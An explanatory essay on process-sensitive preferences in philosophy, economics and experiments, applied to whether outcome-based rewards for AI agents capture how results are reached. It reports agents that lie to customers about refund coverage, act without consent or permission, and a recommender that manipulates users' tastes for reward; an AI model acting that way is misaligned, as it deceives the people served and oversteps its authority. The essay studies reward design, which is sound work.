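# Caring about how an outcome comes about, and whether rewards for results can capture it

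## Outcomes and the ways they come about

People judge both results and how they came about. A voter may welcome a new law and still resent that the government imposed it by decree. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have terms for such judgments, and computer scientists have needed terms too since they began training software agents by scoring what the agents achieve. A result's causal route is the chain of acts and events that led to it, including who acted and what served as a means. The economist Amartya Sen uses "culmination outcome" for the final result alone and "comprehensive outcome" for the result together with the process that produced it.

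Suppose a customer asks an assistant, human or artificial, to recover 200 dollars from a shop. The assistant could succeed in three ways. On route A, it sends an honest claim and the shop pays. On route B, it falsely claims that the goods were damaged and the shop pays. On route C, it enters the shop's computer system and issues the refund itself. The customer's balance rises by 200 dollars each time, so the balance can't explain why a customer who is pleased with A may well be uneasy about B and appalled by C.

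Real cases are similar, though messier. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models as patient advocates, who deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 simulated runs, but it broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921. It lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or wrote without the necessary evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88 (some runs count more than once). An airline case in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) comes close to route B. An agent earned full marks even though it had told a customer that insurance would cover a refund for a missed meeting. The policy covered only health and weather.

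### What an objection can be about

Two customers may reject route C for different reasons. One may care about who decided. Somebody at the shop approves the payment on routes A and B, though on B because of a lie, but nobody there approves anything on C. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that standard models of rational choice need significant changes to allow for this. A customer may object to how the decision was made even if the shop was not wronged, for example because the assistant filed an honest claim without asking her first. Most of the permission failures that Vasudevan and colleagues recorded concerned the patient's consent.

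Another complaint about Route B is that the assistant used an employee's false belief as a tool. The classic treatment of such complaints is the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the principle sometimes permits a person to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it forbids causing the same harm as a means to that end. The standard example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who hits a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die.

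The refund example can also be changed so that the false belief is a side effect rather than a means. In this version, the assistant writes an honest but clumsy letter to a shop that refunds every claim whatever the reason, expecting a hurried employee to misread it as a report of damage. The employee forms the false belief, as the assistant foresaw, but the refund does not depend on it. In practice, the line between means and side effects is hard to draw. Some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that critics of the principle see no principled way to call them side effects. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, show that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A judgment that somebody used a harm as a means may therefore partly reflect disapproval.

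If the shop's software instead pays out the 200 dollars by mistake, and the assistant notices but keeps quiet, the assistant has let something happen rather than done it. Philosophers have long disputed whether that difference matters morally. James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two behaved equally badly and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm, among others, doubts that the two cases are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* rightly separates this dispute from the one about intention, because killing and intending a death can each occur without the other. A driver who fatally runs someone over without noticing has killed without intending to, while a person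 who lets a child drown in order to inherit has intended a death without killing.

Sometimes the result arrives, and the agent caused it, but the plan had nothing to do with it. Donald Davidson's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reproduces, is a man who shoots at his victim and misses by a mile. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, and the pigs trample the victim to death. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the shop, the false damage claim might reach an employee who ignores it but, with the file open, notices that the shop had overcharged the customer by 200 dollars and pays the money back. The assistant lied, and the lie led to the payment, yet nobody paid because of being deceived. A customer who objects to profiting from deception could keep this money with a clear conscience, though she might still dismiss the assistant. (Courts sort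 similar cases when they ask about proximate cause, meaning a factual cause that is connected to the harm closely enough, or in the right way, for legal liability.)

If the shop would have paid on an honest claim, the lie on route B gained the customer nothing. If it would have refused, she has 200 dollars only because she lied, and some people will find that worse. But it is easy to give too much weight to what would have happened otherwise. Howard-Snyder illustrates this with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, even though the prisoner would have died anyway.

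### Objecting to a route and objecting to its effects

The customer may object to route B because the shop will find out and close her account. This objection is instrumental, since she dislikes the route for what it leads to. She may instead object because it was a lie and she does not want money from a lie whatever comes of it, which is a non-instrumental objection. One way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows such a chain of questions, in which helping people is good because it meets their needs, which is good, perhaps, because it pleases them, and so on until the answer is that something just is good. The customer's objection is instrumental if her answers stop at closed accounts and lost trust, and non-instrumental if they stop at the lie.

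The two objections are easily confused, because routes A, B and C produce the same balance but differ in most of their other effects. Route B leaves a false damage report in the shop's records, possibly a reprimand for someone in the warehouse, and stricter checks for the next customer. Route C leaves a compromised computer system. When people speak of reaching the same outcome by different routes, they have usually held one number fixed and let everything else vary, so a preference for A over B may only be a preference about reprimands and records. Everyday cases rarely separate the two objections, because bad routes tend to have bad effects, and both objections then lead to the same choice.

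Thought experiments can partly separate instrumental from non-instrumental objections. G. E. Moore proposed to find out what is good in itself by considering each thing as if it existed entirely alone. In the refund case, we can suppose that nobody ever discovers the lie, that the shop deletes the report the same night, and that no employee or later customer feels any effect. If the customer still objects, her objection seems non-instrumental, but she may not believe the stipulation, or may be unable to set aside a dislike she learned from lies with ordinary consequences. She must also consider the 200-dollar balance together with the lie, because the balance considered alone has no history.

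Someone can object to the lie non-instrumentally without counting it as one more bad thing in the outcome. Warren Quinn, defending the distinction between doing and allowing harm, held that doing harm conflicts with a stronger right than allowing harm does, one that takes more to override. He denied that doing harm is especially bad in itself. A customer could similarly hold that the shop has a right not to be deceived, without holding that the world is better when nobody infringes that right.

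### Counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes theories that explain causal claims through statements of the form "if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred", and reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version. Franz and Hans illustrate one reason for that doubt.

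A causal model makes such statements precise. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation specifies how one variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and igniter together determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If someone forces the flame to low while the knob is set to high, the meat comes out rare and the knob stays at high.

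The refund needs only three equations:

- Approved = 1 if the shop receives a claim, and 0 otherwise.
- Refunded = 1 if Approved = 1 or the assistant breaks in, and 0 otherwise.
- Change in balance = 200 × Refunded.

All three routes change the balance by 200. If we intervene to set Approved to 0, as if the manager had frozen all refunds, the change in balance drops to 0 on routes A and B but stays at 200 on route C. The shop's decision was therefore part of the route only on A and B, and we cannot tell this from the final balances.

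The same model cannot distinguish route A from route B, because it has one variable for claims and none for whether a claim is true. Anyone who objects to the lie has to add a variable for truth. Counterfactuals also depend on the modeler's choices. Without the lie, the customer on route B would not have received her money if the modeler simply removes the claim, but she would have if the modeler adds an equation by which the assistant sends an honest claim whenever it does not send a false one.

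### Agents, policies and rewards

In computer science, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses in each situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run: the customer's request, the letter, the shop's reply, the credit to the account. A policy also covers situations that never arise. For example, an assistant's policy might be to send an honest claim first and break in if the shop refuses. If the shop accepts the claim, this assistant's trajectory is identical to that of an assistant that sends the same claim but would never break in.

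Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its policy toward behavior that brings more total reward. The designer uses the reward to convey what the agent should achieve, but it may leave out much of what the designer or the customer cares about. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) write in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, agents typically maximize their expected return "by any means necessary". One of their examples is a recommendation system that scores well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have. The users' preferences become a means to reward, much as the employee's belief becomes a means on route B.

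### Three readings of "outcome-based reward"

Researchers who train language models commonly divide rewards into outcome-based ones and process-based ones, which depend on the steps taken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process-based reward as a sum of scores for intermediate steps, and gives mathematical reasoning as the leading application. Scoring the steps is attractive there largely because it can improve the answers, whereas a verdict on the final answer does not identify the step that went wrong. This interest in process is quite different from the customer's dislike of lying.

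Published definitions of "outcome-based" differ. The strictest is a score on the final state, which *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the last state of the trajectory and r is the function that scores it. The designer decides what the state includes, which might be only the customer's balance or might also cover the shop's records and access logs. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench comes close to this definition, since it checks the final database and the agent's final message but not the required steps in between. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. That figure overstates what a customer would mind, because one frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a software tool in the same message.

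A score may also come at the end from a grader who sees only some of the evidence. The verifier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* receives the task and the final answer, without the reasoning, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. Similarly, a customer might rate the assistant after reading "refund received", or a supervisor might have the whole correspondence but never have seen the goods. Graders also misread the evidence they have. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a language model acting as judge flagged 63 airline runs that had earned full reward. Review confirmed 60 of the flags. In one of the other three, the judge had mistaken an agent's explicit refusal for an approval.

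In the broadest sense, an outcome-based reward is any score of the whole recorded history given after the run ends. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines an outcome-based reward model as one that assigns a single score to a completed sequence. That sequence can contain every step, so the score can depend on how the result was reached as well as on the result itself. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 46.7% of their patient advocates' runs succeeded when judged by the required outcomes alone, while 33.8% passed a stricter grade that also used the log to check permissions, evidence and prohibited actions. Neither score included a further 134 rules of conduct, which call for a judgment about the transcript.

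In the narrow sense, an outcome-based reward is a training score computed from the result of a run and not from the steps taken. A score on the whole history may not be outcome-based in this sense, but in the broad sense it is the most permissive case. Whether an outcome-based reward can express the customer's objection to route B may therefore depend on whether the reward scores the final state, a grader's evidence or the full record.

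## Preferences over processes in choice theory

The word "outcome" is similarly ambiguous when economists ask what people's preferences are about. In a standard model of rational choice, each person ranks options, which are usually final results such as bundles of goods. In a 1997 paper, Sen questioned this focus on final results with two examples about manners.

In one example, a guest arriving at a garden party immediately spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host made her sit in it, but when she has to choose for herself, she takes a plainer one. In the other, a guest prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from the fruit basket, though he would be very pleased if somebody pressed it on him.

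The woman in the garden seems to have inconsistent preferences about chairs if we describe only the culmination outcomes (who sits where, who eats what), but she has one steady ranking if we describe comprehensive outcomes. She most prefers that the host give her the comfortable chair, then that she take a plain chair herself, and last that she take the comfortable one herself.

*On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) recounts how Sen later applied the same distinction to more serious matters. A presidential candidate who says that what matters is "to win it fairly" wants a comprehensive outcome. Two women may be equally undernourished, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food, and a description of their bodies omits this difference. Qizilbash uses the distinction to clarify a dispute about whether Sen is a consequentialist, meaning someone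 who judges by outcomes alone. The answer depends on the kind of outcome. Qizilbash calls a view "narrow" consequentialism if only culmination outcomes count and "broad" if only comprehensive outcomes count. A candidate who would rather lose than cheat can be a consequentialist in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

### Why the guest leaves the chair alone

Sen offered four explanations of the guest's restraint. She may be protecting her reputation, since people who grab the best chair may get fewer favors later. She may think it wrong to take the best seat when others would like it too. She may expect the looks she would get to spoil her enjoyment of the chair, in which case the act of choosing directly lowers her welfare. Or she may just be following a convention of good manners, without considering reputation, comfort or ethics.

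An observer who sees a guest in a plain chair can't tell which explanation is right, but changing the party would help. Among strangers she will never meet again, she has little reason to protect her reputation by leaving the best chair free. If everyone else is indoors, nobody can show disapproval. A moral commitment would still lead her to leave the chair in both cases, provided that somebody else wants it. A convention might do the same, but not in a country where hosts expect guests to take the best seat.

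Only the concern for reputation is clearly instrumental, like the refund customer's fear that the shop will close her account. The chooser's discomfort at the looks she gets is harder to classify, because it is an effect of choosing but she feels it while she chooses. Sen took it as a reason to let a person's utility depend on the process of choice as well as on the goods she gets.

### Indifferent and separable rankings

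Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, built on Sen's paper and extended the formal theory of preference to cover processes. In Sandbu's notation, (x, a) is result x reached by process a, and a person ranks these pairs instead of ranking results alone. Two properties of such a ranking matter most:

- A ranking is process-indifferent if (x, a) and (x, b) are equally good for every result x and any two processes a and b.
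- A ranking is process-separable if, whenever (x, a) is at least as good as (y, a), (x, b) is also at least as good as (y, b), for any results x and y and any processes a and b.

Process-indifference means that the process makes no difference at all. Process-separability means only that the process never changes the order of the results.

Anyone who is process-indifferent is also process-separable, as long as her ranking is transitive. Suppose she finds x at least as good as y under process a. Because she is process-indifferent, she finds (x, b) exactly as good as (x, a), and (y, a) exactly as good as (y, b). By transitivity, she finds x at least as good as y under process b too.

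The reverse does not hold, and Sandbu's example of a runner who may cheat shows why. Imagine two such runners, Ana and Ben, with these rankings, best first:

- Ana: win fairly, win by cheating, lose fairly, lose by cheating.
- Ben: win fairly, lose fairly, win by cheating, lose by cheating.

Both runners prefer winning to losing, whether they run fairly or cheat, so both rankings are process-separable. Neither ranking is process-indifferent, because both runners would rather win fairly than by cheating. They differ in how much they would give up for fairness.

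Suppose winning is worth 10 points, losing is worth nothing, and running fairly adds a fixed bonus. With a bonus of 4, a fair win scores 14, a crooked win 10, a fair loss 4 and a crooked loss 0, which is Ana's order. With a bonus of 15, the same cases score 25, 10, 15 and 0, which gives Ben's order. Any bonus between 0 and 10 produces Ana's order, and any bonus above 10 produces Ben's. Ana would therefore give up something for a fair race, but not the victory, while Ben would give up at least the victory.

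Ben's ranking of the four cases doesn't show how much he cares about winning fairly. It would be the same whether he would cheat for an Olympic title or would never cheat at all. To find out what prize, if any, would lead him to cheat, we would have to vary the prize and see where he switches. Experimenters have tried to measure how much people value a procedure.

Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's about life expectancy, which starts from the common belief that women have a biological advantage. In one case nobody discriminates, and a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71. In the other, discrimination against the woman brings both to 74. The total is 148 years in each case, so someone who looked only at the years, and cared about equality as well as the total, would choose the second. Sen thought it reasonable for a principle of non-discrimination to outweigh the equal result.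 This is close to Ben's pattern of ranking a less equal result from a fair process above a more equal result from an unfair one.

A third runner, Cora, would most like to win fairly, then to lose fairly, then to lose despite cheating, and last to win by cheating. She prefers winning to losing when she runs fairly but losing to winning when she cheats, so her ranking is not process-separable. Adding a fixed bonus for fairness to the value of winning could not produce this ranking, because neither cheating outcome receives the bonus and she would still rank winning by cheating above losing.

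The refund customer could resemble any of these runners, and the difference would matter once the assistant had lied to the shop. A customer like Ben would wish it had not lied but would now rather have the 200 dollars than not. A customer like Cora would rather the shop had seen through the lie. A rating based on the customer's balance ranks the results within each route correctly for a customer like Ben, though it misjudges the routes themselves. For a customer like Cora, it ranks the results on route B in the wrong order.

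Whether a ranking counts as separable depends partly on how the theorist divides up the processes. If the processes are "the host decides" and "I decide", the guest in the garden is like Cora rather than Ben, because she prefers the comfortable chair under the first and the plain chair under the second. But a finer description could distinguish taking a seat considerately from grabbing one. Nobody can grab a chair that no one else wants, so "the plain chair, by grabbing" is not a possible case, and the reversal disappears.

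### The fruit tray and the Weak Axiom

Economists often have to infer preferences from choices, which requires the choices to be consistent. The usual test is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) states it as the combination of two conditions that Sen formulated in 1971, both of which compare choices from a smaller and a larger menu. Under condition alpha, someone who chooses an option from the larger menu also chooses it from the smaller one if it is available there. Condition beta deals with ties. If she would be content to choose either of two options from the smaller menu, and one of them is among her choices from the larger menu, then the other must be too.

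The polite guest's choices violate alpha. He takes a mango from a tray with two mangoes and several apples, but he takes an apple if one mango is removed before he chooses. The remaining mango was good enough for him when he had more options, and the fruit itself has not changed.

He can also violate beta. Suppose he likes pears exactly as much as mangoes and the tray holds one of each. Each is the last of its kind, so manners give him no reason to prefer one, and he is content with either. If there were a second mango, he would take a mango and leave the pear.

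Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give a more exact version of this guest, whom they call Polite Pauline. She avoids taking the last fruit of its kind if she can, and otherwise wants the largest fruit available. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple. If we remove one apple, she takes the banana, because both remaining fruits are the last of their kind and the banana is larger. Her choices again violate alpha, but this time she looks greedy.

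Yet Pauline's choices follow from one stable ranking once we describe each fruit by both its size and whether she can take it politely. She ranks every fruit she can take politely above every fruit she can't, and within each group she ranks larger fruits above smaller ones. An apple's size is the same on any tray, but whether it is a polite choice depends on what else is on the tray, so Dietrich and List call politeness a relational property.

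A person can care about process and still make choices that satisfy the Weak Axiom. A guest might enjoy fruit more when the host hands it to him than when he helps himself, but prefer mangoes to apples either way and not care whether he takes the last one. He takes a mango from every tray that has one, and his choices satisfy the axiom although he is not process-indifferent. Sandbu proved that the axiom still holds when preferences include processes, if certain separability conditions are met. The guest is a simple case, because one process applies to all the fruit on a tray and he ranks the fruits the same way under each process.

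Dietrich and List also describe a professor whose order of preference does change. She votes for a university reform if the dean and the president followed the relevant procedures beforehand and against it if they did not, though the reform and its consequences would be the same. The menu is "reform" or "no reform" both times, so no single ranking of the two can explain both votes. Her preferences are not separable, and the axiom fails for her choices among results.

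People with separable preferences can still appear to violate the axiom when they must choose the process along with the result. Ben's ranking is separable. He wins a race that he can win fairly, but he runs fairly and loses when he could win only by cheating. Someone who records only wins and losses will see him choose winning over losing in the first race and losing over winning in the second, which violates the axiom. Ana also prefers to run fairly, but she wins both races, so her record is consistent. An inconsistent record of results can therefore be a sign that a person cares about something besides results, but people who care about the process can also leave a consistent record.

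Ben's choices become consistent once the record includes how he ran. He chose a fair win over a fair loss and a fair loss over a crooked win, which matches his ranking. Some philosophers worry that enough redescription of this kind could make any set of choices look consistent, so the theory would rule out nothing.

### When a process matters because of its function

We cannot tell from Ben's ranking why he values a fair race. Sandbu argued that people often value processes in a way he called dependent non-instrumental valuation, which differs from valuing them instrumentally or simply in themselves. The process has this value only because it serves to bring about some result, which makes the value dependent. The value is still non-instrumental, because it does not come from the result.

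Voting is a useful test. A citizen votes in a clean election, knowing that her ballot will almost certainly not decide it. Her candidate loses, and she is still glad that she voted. It is hard to see how the value of her vote could come from its effect on the result. But voting does not seem to be valuable simply in itself either. Most people would say that there is little point in voting in a rigged election, where officials burn the ballots and announce a winner they have already picked, even though the voter does the same things.

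The test is stronger if the officials rig the election in favor of her own candidate. She is then certain to get the result she wants. If she cared about elections only as a means to that result, she should welcome the fraud. Many voters would feel that somebody had taken their vote away. Rigged elections also have bad long-term effects, but some voters would still mind if the fraud happened only once, was never discovered and left the country as well governed as before.

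Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reach a related conclusion about objects. They hold that a thing can be valuable for its own sake even if its value does not depend only on its internal properties. Shelly Kagan's well-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People value it because of what Lincoln did with it, although it is no longer of use in freeing anyone and an identical pen would be worth very little.

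A citizen can value taking part in an election and still care who wins. She compares the candidates and votes for the one she thinks better, and she also thinks it good to have had a part in the decision. Similarly, a race is hardly worth running unless people try to win it, but a runner who tries as hard as she can may still value the race more than the medal. A critic may say that valuing a process in this way is self-defeating, because a citizen who votes for the sake of voting is no longer trying to influence who governs. That criticism does apply to an electorate that cared only about taking part and marked names at random. Its elections would not be a sensible way to choose a government, and voting would lose its dependent value, as one would expect if that value depends on voting's function.

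An act can contribute to a result that would have come about without it, as the case of Franz and Hans showed. So a citizen's ballot can have a function to lose even if, as the critic might also point out, one ballot in millions changes nothing. Her ballot is part of how the winner came to power in a clean election, where officials count it and the total settles who wins, but not in the rigged one.

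Approval in the refund case can work the same way. Suppose the assistant breaks into the shop's system, issues the refund, and only then persuades a manager to sign the form. The customer now has the money and a genuine signature. If she wanted the signature only as protection against a later dispute, she should be satisfied. But she may have wanted the manager to decide whether the shop would pay, and the manager signed too late to do that. In that case, the approval would have been valuable to her only if the payment had depended on it, even though the money is worth the same either way.

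### Preferences that never show in choice

Suppose a woman wants her brother to help pay for their mother's care, and to do it freely. She can press him or say nothing. If she presses and he pays, their mother has the money, but the gift is not the one the woman hoped for. She can't choose "he pays of his own accord", because that choice has to be his. If she says nothing, we might infer that she is leaving room for a free gift, but she would also say nothing if she were shy, or sure that he would refuse. The guest in the garden has a milder version of the problem. She would like the host to offer her the good chair, but if she hints at it, the offer is no longer quite what she wanted.

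No fruit tray can offer both the last mango and a mango with another one left behind, so we can never watch the guest choose between them. In this case we can compare them indirectly, using an apple. He prefers a mango to an apple when there are two mangoes, and he prefers an apple to the last mango. If an apple is worth the same to him on both trays, he prefers a mango with another left behind to the last one.

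We could ask people about choices they will never face. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Dreier to use a person's imagined choices to test whether her apparently inconsistent real choices are rational. Mamou replies that imagined choices may be evidence of rationality but do not establish it, and finds it implausible that people should have to work through impossible comparisons before they can describe their own options. For the woman and her brother, though, what she says may be the best evidence available. She would have to say it out of his hearing, because knowing how much she wanted a freely given gift would put him under pressure to give one.

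## Experiments on how much people value procedures and intentions

Experimenters can vary how much money people would have to give up for a good process. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) did this with freedom of choice in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*. They had 108 undergraduates play a card game for money under two simulated managers. One manager let the students pick which deck to draw from, while the other picked for them and made them repeat the turn if they disobeyed. Each student then compared 36 pairs of imaginary job offers with pay between 1 and 9 dollars. Each pair had one offer from each manager, and the manager who allowed choice always paid less.

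When freedom cost 1 dollar, 64% of the students kept it. The share fell to 36% at 2 dollars and 7% at 8 dollars. Most of them, like Ana, would pay for a better process only up to a point.

In the card game, the students may have preferred to choose for themselves because they expected to earn more. A student with a free choice could find the best deck and stay with it, while the second manager spread the draws evenly over good and bad decks. Expected earnings don't fully explain the choices between job offers, though, because every offer stated what it paid. Anyone who cared only about money should have taken the better-paid offer all 36 times.

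The exact price is less reliable, because hypothetical money is easy to turn down. The second manager was also rude ("Always do as I say"), and the students rated that manager 2.80 for fairness on an 11-point scale, compared with 9.22 for the other. Some of them may have turned down the money to avoid rudeness rather than to have more freedom.

DeCaro and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which nobody was rude. Leotti and Delgado offered people a white box that led straight to a payoff and a black box that led to a further choice between two boxes. The payoffs were equally good on both paths, but 64% preferred the black box. Szrek and Baron found that people would pay more for an insurance policy if they could choose it from a set than if somebody else assigned them one from the same set. These results are less decisive about motives, because a second choice may look like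 a second chance to win, and a buyer who can choose her own policy may expect it to suit her better.

The value of choosing also seems to depend on the outcome. In another experiment, DeCaro and colleagues matched the gains and losses under the two managers and asked 79 students to rate their satisfaction with each result from 1 to 9. The students rated gains at 7.14 on average when they had chosen and 6.59 when they had not. For losses, the averages were 2.43 and 2.26, a difference that could be due to chance. A fixed bonus for the process, like the one that reproduced Ana's and Ben's rankings, would have raised both ratings equally. The students still preferred more money to less under either manager, so their rankings could be process-separable even though the bonus varied.

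### Procedural utility

The students were paying for what Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, call procedural utility. This is the well-being people get from how something happens, apart from the results. They trace it to three psychological needs: autonomy (directing one's own actions), relatedness (belonging to a group that respects one) and competence.

*Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) distinguishes three sources of the utility people get from how an outcome comes about. People may value an institution, as they might value democracy for the equality it gives them. They may enjoy an activity, as gamblers enjoy gambling. Or they may care how others treat them and how they treat others. For example, a customer who gets 200 dollars back from a shop might be glad that the shop has an impartial complaints board, that she argued the case herself, or that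 the clerk was polite.

Some of the evidence for procedural utility is weak. Frey and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a store to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. They suggest that customers resent being exploited. But customers who cared only about price would also complain about the increase, so the survey can't separate the two motives.

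*Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* holds the result constant and varies only whether people get it by acting or by doing nothing. Fewer people chose the more popular of two options when they could get it by doing nothing, and more people chose the less popular option when they could get it that way. Laziness would have favored whichever option required no action, so it can't explain the first change. But both changes brought the choices closer to an even split, which careless answers could also do.

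Frey and Stutzer tested whether people value political participation rights in themselves by comparing Switzerland's 26 cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. Foreign residents have no such rights but live under the same cantonal policies. In more than 6,000 interviews between 1992 and 1994, residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners in cantons with weak participation rights, and 0.80 points more satisfied in cantons with strong ones. If better policies benefit citizens and foreigners alike, the additional 0.25 points should come from having the rights.

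After allowing for income, health, language and other differences, Frey and Stutzer found that each additional point on their six-point index of participation rights was associated with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with life. The rise was 2.3 percentage points smaller among foreigners, a difference that Frey and Stutzer attribute to procedural utility. Between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest, this procedural effect amounts to about 9 percentage points, compared with a difference of 6.5 between the highest and lowest income groups.

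This comparison rules out an instrumental explanation only if citizens and foreigners benefit equally from what the cantons decide. Frey and Stutzer assume they do, partly because national law sets most of the economic restrictions on foreigners. But citizens can use a referendum to get the schools and taxes they want, and foreigners who want different schools gain less from the same vote, even if nobody discriminates against them.

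People also did not report more satisfaction where more citizens voted. Frey and Stutzer suggest that having the right to take part matters more than using it. That is plausible, but we would also expect this result if citizens valued the right as insurance against bad laws, which they could be glad to have without wanting to use.

### Having a say

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to state one's views to whoever is making a decision. In 1975, Thibaut and Walker argued that people want voice because it lets them influence the result. In 1988, Lind and Tyler proposed that people also care about what being heard implies about their standing. Someone whose boss or judge listens to her can infer that she is a respected member of the group, whether or not she gets her way.

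The two accounts differ most clearly on hearings held when it is too late to change the decision. Thibaut and Walker's account implies that such a hearing is worth nothing, while Lind and Tyler's implies that it could still be worth something, unless people see it as a sham, in which case it might be worse than no hearing.

Real disputes show how much fairness can matter, but they make it hard to tell whether people value it for its own sake or for the results they expect from it. Frey and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Lind and others of litigants who had gone through arbitration and could either accept the award or go to trial. The size of the award affected their decision, but whether they thought the procedure was fair mattered more. This could still be instrumental, because a litigant who thinks the arbitrator was fair has reason to expect much the same award from a judge, and may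 accept it simply to save the cost of a trial.

Lind and Tyler also found that people arrested for domestic violence were less likely to offend again if the arresting officers had treated them with respect. Officers may find it easier to be respectful to people who are calmer and less likely to reoffend anyway.

*Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?* (Benz and Stutzer, 2003) used a survey of 22,622 British employees in 1,774 firms to study how often workers could express their views on pay to their managers, rather than whether they thought a procedure was fair. Workers with more opportunity to express their views were more satisfied with their pay, even after the study controlled for their earnings and type of work. This makes it unlikely that they were satisfied only because expressing their views had already raised their pay. But a worker whose manager listens may also expect a better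 raise next year, which her current pay does not reflect.

Tyler tested how much people value having a voice by asking retirees to choose between two hypothetical investment plans. One offered above-average returns. The other offered average returns but let them discuss their needs and concerns with an adviser. DeCaro and colleagues report that 62% preferred the second plan, even though it meant giving up some hypothetical money. These retirees may also have hoped that an adviser who knew their needs would find them a more suitable plan, so this too could partly be a preference about results.

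### The same loss from a person and from dice

A laboratory game can rule out future benefits by ending after one round. In *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play such a game in pairs. Both players start with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then give points to A as a reward or spend up to 6 points on punishment. Each point B spends on punishment takes three from A.

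If A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6. Punishing A would make B poorer, so B would keep her 6 points if she cared only about money.

In one version of the game, A chose the move. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine whether A gained or lost. Falk and colleagues set the odds to match people's choices in an earlier experiment and showed B those figures in both versions. B stated in advance how she would respond to every possible move.

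When A chose to take 6 points, B's response cost A an average of 8.09 points and B roughly 2.7. When a dice roll determined the same move, the response cost A only 1.43. Similarly, B returned an average of 6.55 points when A chose to give 6, but 1.39 when the dice determined the gift. Across all moves, each further point that A gave or took changed B's response by about 1.2 points when A had chosen the move and by about 0.3 when the dice had determined it.

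B could not have been teaching A a lesson for the next round, because there was no next round. The figures that Falk and colleagues showed B also rule out the explanation that she punished A's choice because she had expected better from people than from dice. It is hard to see why B would pay more to punish A for a choice than for a roll of the dice unless she had some concern for how the outcome came about.

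Results still mattered to some players. When the dice decided, 39% of the players in B's position rewarded gains or punished losses. They may have wanted to even out the money, since A was better off than B after the dice had taken B's points. Another 30% never rewarded or punished anything when the dice decided, whereas nobody did this when A decided.

But the dice removed any act by A as well as A's intention, so the experiment can't show whether B resents a hostile aim or only the fact that another person took her money. A version in which A sometimes pressed the wrong key would help separate these explanations.

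The evidence that people respond to intentions is better for resentment than for gratitude. Falk and colleagues list four earlier studies in which kind intentions made little or no difference to how people responded. In three of the four, the first player could be more or less generous but could not do harm, and Falk and colleagues suspect that the contrast between these choices was too weak. They also criticize an earlier experiment on hostile intentions, in which Blount compared offers from people with random offers. In one condition, she told participants that other people had made the offers when the experimenters had, and some participants may have guessed this.

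### What else could have been offered

We judge people's intentions partly by what else they could have done. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. An offer of 2 dollars out of 10 looks greedy if the proposer could have offered 5, but almost kind if the only alternative was to offer nothing.

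Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied which other offers the proposer could make and found that responders rejected the same 8–2 split at different rates depending on those alternatives. The responder's own payoff doesn't explain the difference, because rejecting the offer always cost her 2 dollars. A dislike of unequal results doesn't explain it either, because the inequality was the same every time.

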